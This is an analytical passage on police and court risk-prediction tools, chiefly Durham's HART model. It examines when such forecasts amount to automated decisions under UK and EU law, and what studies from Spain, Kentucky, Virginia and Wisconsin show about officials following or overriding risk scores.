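In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers thought their scoring software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In practice, managers often paid little attention to candidates with low scores. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), notes that several employers did not know or did not acknowledge that they were taking solely automated decisions.

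In the ICO's case study, software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person was meaningfully involved in decisions about other candidates in the same recruitment exercise.

Checkpoint's protocol similarly had the sergeant consider the other entry conditions only for suspects with a moderate forecast. On the ICO's approach, excluding the other suspects would probably count as a solely automated decision, even though the sergeant carefully considered those with a moderate forecast.

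Durham could have replied that a sergeant still decided what to do with a suspect excluded from Checkpoint, so a person took the decision that mattered. This is reasonable for low forecasts, where a caution or another disposal remained possible, but less so for high ones. Durham could also have replied that sergeants sometimes placed people on Checkpoint against the forecast, as Urwin told MPs. Those exceptions suggest that sergeants had some authority to depart from it. But the ICO expects human involvement in each decision, and exceptions made for other suspects do not provide it where no sergeant considered the case.

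### Three sergeants

Suppose a force uses a model like HART to help with bail decisions after charge. Three sergeants each refuse bail to a man charged with theft and forecast to be high risk. The sergeants have had the same training and are free to disagree with the forecast.

Sergeant A sees the word "high" on the screen, next to a ready-made entry that detention is necessary to prevent an offence, and clicks to confirm it. This decision is solely automated because Sergeant A had the authority to change it but did not review anything. The suspect is entitled to the safeguards in section 50C and also has a strong claim that nobody made the decision that PACE requires.

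Sergeant B reads the forecast and the man's record, then writes: "Agree. Persistent thief, likely to do it again." This is the hardest case. Sergeant B looked at the record before the decision took effect and could have chosen differently. The ICO accepts that a manager makes the decision in a similar example, where the manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. But Sergeant B cannot check a forecast made by hundreds of decision trees the way the manager can check whether the employee was late. The written reason also repeats the criminal history that the model mostly relied on, so it is weak evidence that Sergeant B thought independently.

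Sergeant B's involvement is probably meaningful if the sergeant really read the record, since an officer can study the same record as the model and honestly reach the same view. The force would have trouble proving this from that one line. A line of about the same length would be much better evidence if it read: "Agree. Stole twice on bail last month, nowhere to stay tonight, so a curfew won't work." This addresses the immediate risk and the alternative to detention, neither of which the forecast covers.

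Before seeing the forecast, Sergeant C writes down a provisional view that the man should be released with a curfew. The high forecast then prompts Sergeant C to look at the record again and notice that the man broke a curfew in the spring. Sergeant C refuses bail and records why. The forecast changed the outcome, but a person still made the decision, because the law allows a model to influence an officer. The two entries show what Sergeant C thought at each stage. Such entries could also count against the force if they showed that Sergeant C always changed the provisional view to match the forecast and never explained why.

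Whether a decision is automated depends on the force's rules as well as the officer's effort. Checkpoint's rule as written gave the sergeant no authority to admit a suspect with a high forecast, so Sergeant C's method would not have stopped the decision from being automated.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that it merely produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

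The Court of Justice rejected this argument. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

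Durham both ran the model and used its forecasts, so the same gap would not have arisen there, but the court's attention to practical effect is still relevant. SCHUFA was right that it granted no loans, but that did not matter when its scores largely determined who received one. By the same reasoning, if sergeants almost never departed from HART's forecasts, those forecasts would have been decisions about Checkpoint, whatever the force called them.

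The ruling is weak as a general test because the court did not specify how strongly someone must rely on a score. An officer who considered every case carefully and nearly always agreed with an accurate model might seem to "draw strongly" on it. The UK test is fairer to that officer because it depends on what the officer did, but it is harder for an outsider to apply. If the force publishes the figures, a suspect can find out how often officers followed a forecast more easily than how carefully they thought about it.

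*SCHUFA* does not bind English police or courts, though English judges may take it into account. The Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU, and it concerned the EU's general data protection rules, not the separate directive on police data. Treating a decision as the machine's would also have different consequences, because the EU rule bans such decisions with exceptions, while the UK police rule now mainly requires safeguards.

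### Crime prediction under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions made with them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists place of residence, nationality, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

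The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A system that helps detectives compare a suspect's movements with the times of several burglaries could qualify. HART does not fit this exception well because it forecast future offences. Custody officers had evidence about the current offence, but HART did not help establish who had committed it.

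The Act might still allow a tool like HART. According to the preamble, people should not be judged on predicted behaviour without reasonable suspicion based on facts and without human assessment, and the police already suspect someone they have arrested. A force could argue that its officers combined the forecast with the evidence, so the assessment was not based "solely" on profiling. That argument is plausible if officers did combine them, but much less so if a high forecast was enough to exclude a suspect.

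A tool outside the ban would probably fall into the Act's high-risk category, which includes police systems for assessing the risk of offending or reoffending. Some systems are exempt from that category if they only do preparatory work for a human decision, but a system that profiles people is not. So a developer could not avoid the high-risk duties by describing a reoffending forecast as advice.

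Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

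These duties were due to apply to police risk tools from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban in Article 5 already applies. Neither the ban nor the oversight duty binds police in England and Wales, and the UK has no equivalent statute. The government's long-promised AI Bill had not appeared by November 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

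## Did Durham's officers and the model agree, and which was more accurate?

In autumn 2016 Durham's police force collected blind forecasts from its custody officers and checked how often they matched those of its model, HART. Researchers then followed the suspects for two years to see whose forecasts came true. If officers predict reoffending about as well as the model, a force has less reason to worry when they depart from its forecasts.

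### The blind forecasts of autumn 2016

From 20 September to 9 November 2016, custody officers answered two yes-or-no questions about each suspect on a purpose-built screen. The first was whether the police would arrest the suspect for a new offence in the Durham force area within two years. The second was whether any of those offences would be serious, with murder, attempted murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, sexual offences and firearms offences given as examples. Together, the two answers amounted to a forecast of high, moderate or low risk.

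Urwin had 888 cases to compare. Officers completed about 80% of the required forecasts. They had trouble with the screen and were sometimes unwilling to add another task to their many duties. The missing forecasts could affect the comparison if officers tended to skip certain suspects, such as those they would have had to call high risk, a possibility Urwin acknowledged.

The sample also left out juveniles because of other research under way in the force. HART could make forecasts for juveniles, and its high-risk group was young, averaging 25 years old in the 2013 data, compared with 34 for the low-risk group. The study's results therefore don't cover an age group in which high forecasts may have been common.

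The table shows how the two sets of forecasts compared. The case numbers follow from Urwin's percentages:

| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART: high | 14 (1.58%) | 102 (11.49%) | 18 (2.03%) | 134 (15.09%) |
| HART: moderate | 31 (3.49%) | 354 (39.86%) | 118 (13.29%) | 503 (56.64%) |
| HART: low | 12 (1.35%) | 108 (12.16%) | 131 (14.75%) | 251 (28.27%) |
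| Total | 57 (6.42%) | 564 (63.51%) | 267 (30.07%) | 888 (100%) |

The officers' forecasts matched the model's in 499 cases, or 56.19%. Oswald and colleagues later gave slightly different early figures, probably because they used a slightly different set of cases. In their figures, the forecasts matched in 55.5% of cases, and 61.4% of the officers' forecasts were moderate risk.

Officers and the model disagreed most about who was high risk. HART rated 134 people high risk, and officers agreed about only 14 of them (10.45%). They expected 18 of the others not to be arrested again. Officers considered 57 people high risk in total, but HART gave only those 14 a high forecast.

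### Agreement beyond chance

HART and the officers would often have agreed by chance because both forecast moderate risk in most cases, HART in 56.64% and officers in 63.51%. If their forecasts had been unrelated, both would have been moderate in about 36% of cases (0.5664 × 0.6351), low in 8.5% and high in 1%. They would therefore have agreed in about 45% of cases by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that adjusts for matches expected by chance. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The officers' and HART's forecasts matched in 56.2% of cases, 10.8 percentage points more than the 45.4% expected by chance. Perfect agreement would have been 54.6 points above chance, so kappa is 10.8 divided by 54.6, or about 0.20. Statisticians usually describe that as slight or fair agreement.

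Adjusting for chance also changes which group shows the most agreement. Officers agreed with 70% of HART's moderate forecasts and 52% of its low ones, but chance alone would have produced about 319 of the 354 moderate matches and 75 of the 131 low matches. Urwin wondered whether the high agreement on moderate risk came from officers' understanding of those suspects or from their preference for the category, and on these figures it came mostly from the preference.

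Calculated separately for the two questions, kappa is about 0.30 for whether the police would arrest the suspect again and only about 0.06 for whether the suspect would commit a serious offence. Officers and the model therefore agreed somewhat on who would be arrested again, but hardly more than they would have by chance on who would commit a serious offence. The second question mattered more to the force, since Durham's chief constable said the forecast was mainly meant to keep future serious offenders out of Checkpoint.

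### Why officers so often chose moderate

Urwin suggested that officers avoided low and high forecasts because they feared being wrong. A mistaken low forecast could have consequences for a future victim, and a mistaken high one for the suspect, so an unsure officer would choose moderate. Oswald and colleagues similarly described officers as "uneasy" with forecasts at either extreme.

The evidence that officers were reluctant to make high or low forecasts is stronger for high ones. In the 2013 data, about 12% of custody events were followed by a serious offence, 48% by only non-serious offending and 40% by no offence. If suspects in 2016 were similar, officers made too few high forecasts (6%) and too few low ones (30%). But HART made even fewer low forecasts (28%), so officers were no less likely than the model to forecast low risk.

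Officers may also have made few high forecasts because of the question's wording. An officer asked "do you think" a suspect will commit a serious offence would naturally say yes only if it seemed more likely than not. HART's builders had set it to forecast high risk at much lower probabilities, and only about a third of its high forecasts in the 2013 test preceded a serious offence. So if an officer and the model both estimated a suspect's chance of a serious offence at one in three, the officer would choose moderate and HART would choose high.

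Urwin made the related point that officers did not seem to weigh different errors as the model did, but nobody had asked them to. If the force wanted officers to treat a missed serious offender as worse than a false alarm, it could have told them so, or asked them to give each suspect's risk as a percentage.

Officers' stricter standard for high risk does not explain all of the disagreement. If officers had ranked suspects as HART did but set a higher threshold for high risk, nearly all of their 57 high-risk suspects would have been among HART's 134. But HART rated 43 of the 57 moderate or low. Officers were judging dangerousness on a different basis, and the 2016 study could not show whether that basis was better or worse than HART's.

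Urwin cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who warned that intuitive predictions tend to be too extreme. The results also fit poorly with this warning, because Durham's officers mostly chose the middle category. However, a two-question form with no percentages is a poor test of how confident they were.

### Accuracy after two years

When Durham prepared to show officers HART's forecasts in 2017, it did not know whether the model was more accurate than they were. Motherboard, a technology news site, noted that year that there were no figures for officers' accuracy to compare with the model's. Geoffrey Barnes told the site that full results would take two more years to collect.

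Preliminary results came out in January 2022. They covered people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, whom researchers followed for two years. Thompson and Walker reported the same figures in nearly identical words:

| Measure | HART | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were correct | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Low forecasts that were correct | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Figure reported for serious offences and high risk | 89.8% | 81.2% |

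Overall, HART was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the officers. Neither account gives the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the difference was due to chance. In a sample the size of the 2016 study, it would amount to about 14 people, which could easily happen by chance. On rough assumptions, it would take about 5,000 cases to be reasonably confident that a difference this small was real.

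HART's lead over officers was much larger for low-risk forecasts, which matter to a force that wants to know whom it can safely release. About 21 of every 100 people whom HART rated low risk went on to offend, compared with 33 or 34 of every 100 whom officers rated low risk.

It also seems to account for all of HART's overall lead. If HART and the officers kept making low forecasts as often as they had in autumn 2016, HART's correct low forecasts would make up about 22.3% of all cases and the officers' about 20.0%, a lead of 2.3 points. Since the overall lead was only 1.6 points, officers would have done slightly better on the rest, with about 46% of their high and moderate forecasts correct, compared with 44% of HART's. This is an estimate from incomplete figures, but it suggests that HART's advantage was in identifying people who would not reoffend, and that it was no better than officers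 at separating serious from less serious offenders.

Officers and HART are equally accurate whenever they make the same forecast, so the 1.6-point gap must come entirely from the cases where they disagreed. If those were still about 44% of the total, HART was right in only roughly four more of every 100 disagreements than the officers were. A sergeant who privately disagreed with HART therefore had little reason, from overall accuracy alone, to assume that the model was right.

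That average could hide large differences between types of disagreement. Officers who rated someone low risk when the model forecast a higher risk may have been wrong more often than those who rated someone moderate risk when the model forecast high. The published figures do not separate these cases.

### What 89.8% and 81.2% may measure

The figures for high risk are hard to interpret. According to Thompson, HART "successfully predicted" that 89.8% of people who returned to custody for a serious offence "had been at high risk", compared with 81.2% for officers. Read literally, this means officers had forecast high risk for 81.2% of these people.

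Officers are very unlikely to have identified 81.2% of future serious offenders. In autumn 2016, they rated only 6.42% of suspects high risk, while about 12% of custody events in the 2013 data preceded a serious offence. If both rates still applied, officers could have identified at most 54% of future serious offenders, even if all their high-risk forecasts were right. They could have reached 81.2% only if they made high-risk forecasts much more often after the first seven weeks or if serious offending fell sharply. The literal reading of HART's figure is also doubtful, because the model identified only 52.75% of serious offenders in the 2013 test and was less accurate overall by 2016–17.

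Another plausible reading is that the figures give the share of people with a high forecast who went on to commit any new offence, serious or not. HART's result on that measure was 89.2% in the construction data and 87.9% in the 2013 test, both close to 89.8%. This reading would also match the low-risk figures in the 2022 results, which give the share of people with a given forecast who turned out as predicted.

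The figures could instead give the share of serious offenders whom the forecaster had rated high or moderate risk rather than low. HART scored about 94% on this measure in 2013. This reading is closer to the published wording, which starts from people who committed serious offences, but it matches the earlier results less well.

The figures seem more likely to count any new offence. In that case, they do not show whether HART or the officers were better at identifying dangerous people, because a shoplifter with a high forecast would count as a success. If the figures instead count serious offenders who were not rated low risk, officers wrongly gave low forecasts to about 19% of future serious offenders and HART to about 10%. That would be a strong argument for HART, since Durham most wanted to avoid this error. It would also support Urwin's suggestion in 2016 that officers might make more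 of these errors than the model, even if the officers were better at picking out high-risk suspects.

A full table of forecasts and outcomes would show whether officers or HART were more accurate. In January 2022, Barnes expected to publish a final report but had not confirmed a date, and the report does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. When Kent and colleagues used HART as a case study in June 2026, they drew on the 2018 article by its developers and on Fair Trials, not on any final evaluation. Durham had told Motherboard in 2017 that it would publish the research results as part of an open and transparent approach. It published detailed figures on how often officers and HART agreed, but only a handful of percentages on which of them was right.

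### Noticeably better, or no better than a coin flip?

Barnes, who was judging a model he had built, concluded that experienced officers "do quite well" at anticipating who will be arrested again, but that HART did "noticeably better". That is a fair description of the low forecasts, but it overstates HART's advantage in overall accuracy, which both press reports called marginal.

Barnes also argued that HART was more consistent than officers, who each develop their own rules. But the published results do not show how much officers differed from one another. Measuring that would require several officers to forecast the same suspects.

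HART chose between three outcomes, so someone guessing at random would be right only a third of the time. Both HART and the officers did much better than that. Fair Trials described 53.8% accuracy as "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin", but the coin comparison would only be fair if there were two outcomes.

The criticism would be stronger if the comparison were with rating everyone moderate, which would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. If the share of moderate outcomes was similar in 2016–17, HART was only five or six percentage points more accurate than that method, and the officers were about four points more accurate.

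Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a model designed to avoid some errors more than others. HART was built to miss fewer serious offenders at the expense of more false alarms, which lowers its overall accuracy if serious offences are rare. Officers favoured the most common outcome, which probably raised theirs. The 1.6-point lead may therefore understate how well HART did what Durham wanted, but showing this would require the missing table of errors.

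The model's higher accuracy fits the wider research. Kent and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 31 studies that directly compared risk tools with people's unstructured judgement, and report that the tools are generally more accurate. Urwin cites an older review of 136 studies across many fields, in which people beat statistical methods in only eight, usually because they had more information than the model. Durham's officers also had more information, including national criminal records, while HART relied on records that ended in 2012. This may be why the officers were almost as accurate.

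What the police did with suspects could also have affected the accuracy scores. If Checkpoint's support stopped someone with a moderate forecast from offending, the forecast would count as wrong, even if it was right about what would have happened without the support. Kent and colleagues warn that this is a general problem with measuring risk tools in live use. It would have affected the officers' scores too, though not necessarily to the same extent.

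### Predicting without seeing the forecast

The blind design was the right way to compare officers with HART, because an officer who has seen a forecast may repeat it. However, this design means the study cannot show what officers do when they can see a forecast. They disagreed with HART in 44% of cases, but they might have overridden it less often if they had seen its answer. Some might have changed their minds, and others might have kept their own view but followed the forecast to avoid blame.

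The officers' predictions also did not decide whether anyone got bail or a place on Checkpoint. An officer might forecast high risk more or less readily if the forecast affected those decisions.

Urwin recognised this gap in December 2016, when officers still could not see the forecasts. Urwin wrote that officers might use a forecast when it confirmed what they already thought and disregard it when it did not. The randomised experiment that Durham planned in 2017 could have tested this by comparing officers' decisions with and without the forecast. The results released in January 2022 covered only the accuracy of the predictions.

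## Do officials follow risk scores or set them aside?

Durham planned to show officers HART's forecasts in a random selection of cases, but never published what they did after seeing one. The closest evidence comes from Spain, where police have almost always kept the risk level their system calculates, and from the United States, where judges often depart from the scores they receive.

Neither the Spanish officers nor the American judges closely match custody sergeants. The officers work in a police hierarchy, like custody sergeants, but they decide how to protect a victim, not whether to release a suspect. The judges decide on release, but they usually hear from lawyers first, and nobody can order them to follow a score.

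### Spain: a risk level that officers can raise

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess whether a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer completes a questionnaire about the case, and the system adds up the answers, each with a fixed weight, to produce a risk level. That level determines the woman's protection. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a survey by a group that studies automated decisions.

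Accounts of VioGén say that officers can raise the calculated risk level but mention no power to lower it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents the power to raise it as a safeguard, because ambiguous or badly timed questions could make the level too low. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases. Eticas Foundation's critical audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, repeats the figure without a date, which makes it look more current than it probably is.

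The case of Lobna Hemid, described in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), shows the danger of accepting a low risk level. In Madrid in 2022, an officer went through 35 yes-or-no questions with her, and the VioGén system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. According to the article, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

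Critics attribute the 95% to automation bias. Eticas Foundation concludes that the choice of protection "is being left to an algorithm". Officials' descriptions of VioGén suggest another explanation. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, told AlgorithmWatch that it gives more weight to answers that research has linked to repeat violence, though he declined to disclose the formula. The Ministerio del Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes a model that combines expert knowledge with systematic observation. If the weights are sound, even a careful officer would usually agree with the result, because it is based on answers the officer has just supplied.

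Officers can also influence the risk level before the system calculates it. An officer who is worried about a woman and unsure how to answer a question can choose the answer that indicates higher risk, and then has no need to override the result. A count of overrides does not capture this kind of judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes how Basque police, who use a different tool, must decide whether a man is very jealous and whether he comes from "a different culture to the western one". HART left less room for such judgement because it drew its predictors from the force's records.

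A rough comparison with Durham suggests that seeing a score may still affect officers' judgments. In the 2016 study, officers who could not see HART's forecast put the suspect in a higher risk category than the model did in 151 of 888 cases, or 17%. Spanish officers, who could see the calculated level, raised it in about 5% of cases. The gap does not measure deference, because the two systems have different categories and the Spanish officers had themselves supplied the answers used to calculate the level.

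The 2014 figure also describes an older system. VioGén 2 came into use in October 2024, and a new police protocol followed on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The reform abolished the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Eticas Foundation had found that 45% of cases received that level.

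Criticism continued after the reform. In October 2026, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The most serious violence is rare, so this small share does not prove that the ratings are too low. By December, the interior ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*). The new factors would change how risk is calculated, but officers might still accept the result as readily as before.

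### Kentucky: an effect that faded

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that Kentucky has used an algorithm since 1976 to assess defendants before trial. In 2011, the state required risk assessment in bail decisions, hoping judges would release more low-risk defendants without asking for money. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied how judges' decisions changed.

In the following months, the share of people whom judges released without requiring bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among defendants with low or moderate scores (The Intercept, 2020). But by the beginning of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at a Kentucky policy centre, had also noticed judges overriding the tool.

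The number of people released from jail changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. This is compatible with the 13-point rise because some of the people whom judges excused from paying would otherwise have paid and been released anyway.

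Other things also change over time, so a different mix of defendants, for example, could explain part of the later decline. Still, the pattern suggests that a short evaluation of a tool like HART could mislead. Researchers who stopped after a few months would have concluded that Kentucky's judges followed the advice.

### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

A risk score can affect a decision by giving an official new information. It can also affect who gets blamed if the decision goes wrong. The economist Alex Albright found a way to separate these effects using Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

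Before June 2011, judges received each defendant's predicted risk. The reform left the prediction unchanged but added a recommendation of lenient bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright compared decisions on either side of the risk cut-off, before and after the change. If a score works only by improving a judge's predictions, the recommendation should have made no difference, because judges already had the prediction. Lenient bail should have become more common for lower-risk defendants if a recommendation also makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge.

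Albright found the second pattern and explains it by the "cover" that a lenient recommendation gives a judge. If the defendant offends after release, the judge can point out that the official advice was to be lenient. The judges had not necessarily learned anything about the defendant from the recommendation.

Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Judges who override a recommendation are therefore not always correcting it based on better knowledge of the case.

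HART's "high risk" label is a prediction, which a sergeant could treat as one fact about a suspect. Checkpoint's moderate-risk rule also attached a course of action to each forecast, making it a recommendation. Albright's findings suggest that this could change sergeants' decisions even if they learned nothing new from the forecast. A sergeant who broke the rule to admit a high-risk suspect also couldn't have used it to defend the decision if that person then hurt someone.

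Kentucky also had a programme that automatically released some low-level arrestees without bail, so it did not depend on judges' willingness to follow advice. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut these arrestees' total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The programme covered minor cases, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the advisory scores.

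### Virginia: judges with other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing two groups. People convicted of nonviolent felonies were recommended for diversion from jail or prison if they had a low score. Sex offenders could be given a longer sentence if they had a high score. Judges kept the final say in both cases.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the scores' influence by comparing people just on either side of a cut-off. These people are almost identical, so any difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion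 received it.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform. Among nonviolent offenders, judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so the overall rate of imprisonment did not change. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which the researchers took as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

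Many of the departures involved young defendants. They tended to have high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges were systematically lenient with them. After the reform, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points.

These judges may not have misjudged risk. Courts have traditionally been more lenient with young people because they are less blameworthy, and a risk score does not measure blame. An English custody officer could have a similar reason to depart from HART, because a suspect's age and maturity bear on whether to prosecute, while HART used age only to predict offending.

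The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that responded most to them, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

The tool could only authorise longer sentences for sex offenders, and those who scored just above the cut-off did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But sentences for sex offenders as a whole unexpectedly became shorter. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection to be lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis",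 after a prisoner whose crimes featured in American political advertisements in the 1980s.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published the final version of the study in an economics journal. Their main findings were again that judges responded to the scores, but that judges' discretion limited the effect and there were no detectable gains in public safety.

### Dane County: a randomised trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the kind of experiment Durham had planned. When people in the county's jail first appear in court, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a risk assessment in about half of hearings.

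The Public Safety Assessment gives a defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses the defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered the cases in order, and court staff supplied the assessment only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not influence the number, so the two groups were comparable.

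Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and reported that the assessment had little overall impact on decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the same cases in a way that shows what lay behind that result. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| | Assessment not shown | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
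| Decision matched a recommendation of release without payment | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Decision matched a recommendation of cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| All decisions that imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Officials agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. Some people paid cash bail who otherwise would not have, but about as many others avoided it, so the overall rate of bail hardly changed. That rate alone would not have shown the tool's influence.

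Decisions matched the recommendation in three-quarters of the cases where it was available, and in 70% of the cases where nobody in the courtroom had seen it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the first figure alone could make deference look more widespread than it was. VioGén's 95% agreement rate has no such comparison, so nobody can tell how much of it is due to the computer.

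The assessment reduced disagreements from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases, a drop of just under a fifth. In Durham, officers and HART disagreed in 44% of the blind cases. If a visible forecast had the same effect there, they would have disagreed in about 36%. If Durham's officers had behaved like the Spanish police, the figure would have been close to 5%, and the field evidence is compatible with either figure.

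*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results, which cover the full period and supersede the interim ones. It found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% were released without payment when the assessment was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

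These changes had no detectable effect on new accusations, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of people in the assessment group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the tool did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

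Lawyers on both sides also saw the assessment when it was available, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments rather than the commissioner's own reading. A custody sergeant usually hears no such arguments when considering a forecast. The published summary averages the results over two and a half years, so it cannot show whether the effect faded as it did in Kentucky.

The county began supplying the assessment in all eligible cases on 3 January 2020, before the results were available (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report came four years later.

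### Differences between judges

Officials differ widely in how often they follow a tool's advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when a pretrial tool recommended release, about 15% of judges followed the advice less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations in as many as 66% of cases.

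The judges in RAND's study often departed from the tool's advice because they gave more weight than it did to a defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. This resembles the risk that a custody officer will count a suspect's record twice. A judge's age, previous job and area also helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, but the factors researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

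Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations more often. In Virginia, racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to risk scores. Both findings can be right, because the tools, the decisions and the judges' previous habits all differed. A police force cannot assume from either study that following forecasts more closely would make its decisions fairer.

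These differences weaken Durham's hope that HART's forecasts would make decisions more consistent between sergeants. Two sergeants who receive the same forecast will treat suspects alike only if they respond to it in the same way.

### Why officials defer

Automation bias can come from too much faith in computers. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes the concern that officers may believe a tool is more objective or knowledgeable than they are, and so overlook information the tool does not use.

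Time pressure can also lead officials to follow a forecast, even if they have no particular faith in computers, because agreeing with it is quicker than checking it. But busy officers may equally ignore a tool that adds to their work, as Durham's officers sometimes did with the form for blind forecasts.

An official who fears blame may follow a risk score without trusting it. Suppose a sergeant thinks a man with a high forecast is safe to release. If the sergeant detains him, nobody will ever know whether he would have offended. If the sergeant releases him and he attacks someone, the forecast will be in the file. That may be enough for the sergeant to follow the forecast despite believing it is wrong.

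The same fear can make a low forecast useful to an officer who already wants to release someone. Kentucky's recommendations and Virginia's low scores for sex offenders both seem to have worked this way. By the same reasoning, officials may be afraid to release someone with a high forecast, but the studies provide less direct evidence of this.

Spanish officers have the opposite incentive, because raising a woman's risk level protects them from blame if a man attacks her later, though it uses up police time. They raised the level in only about 5% of cases, which suggests either that they agreed with the computer or that its level already gave them enough protection.

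### Why officials disregard a score

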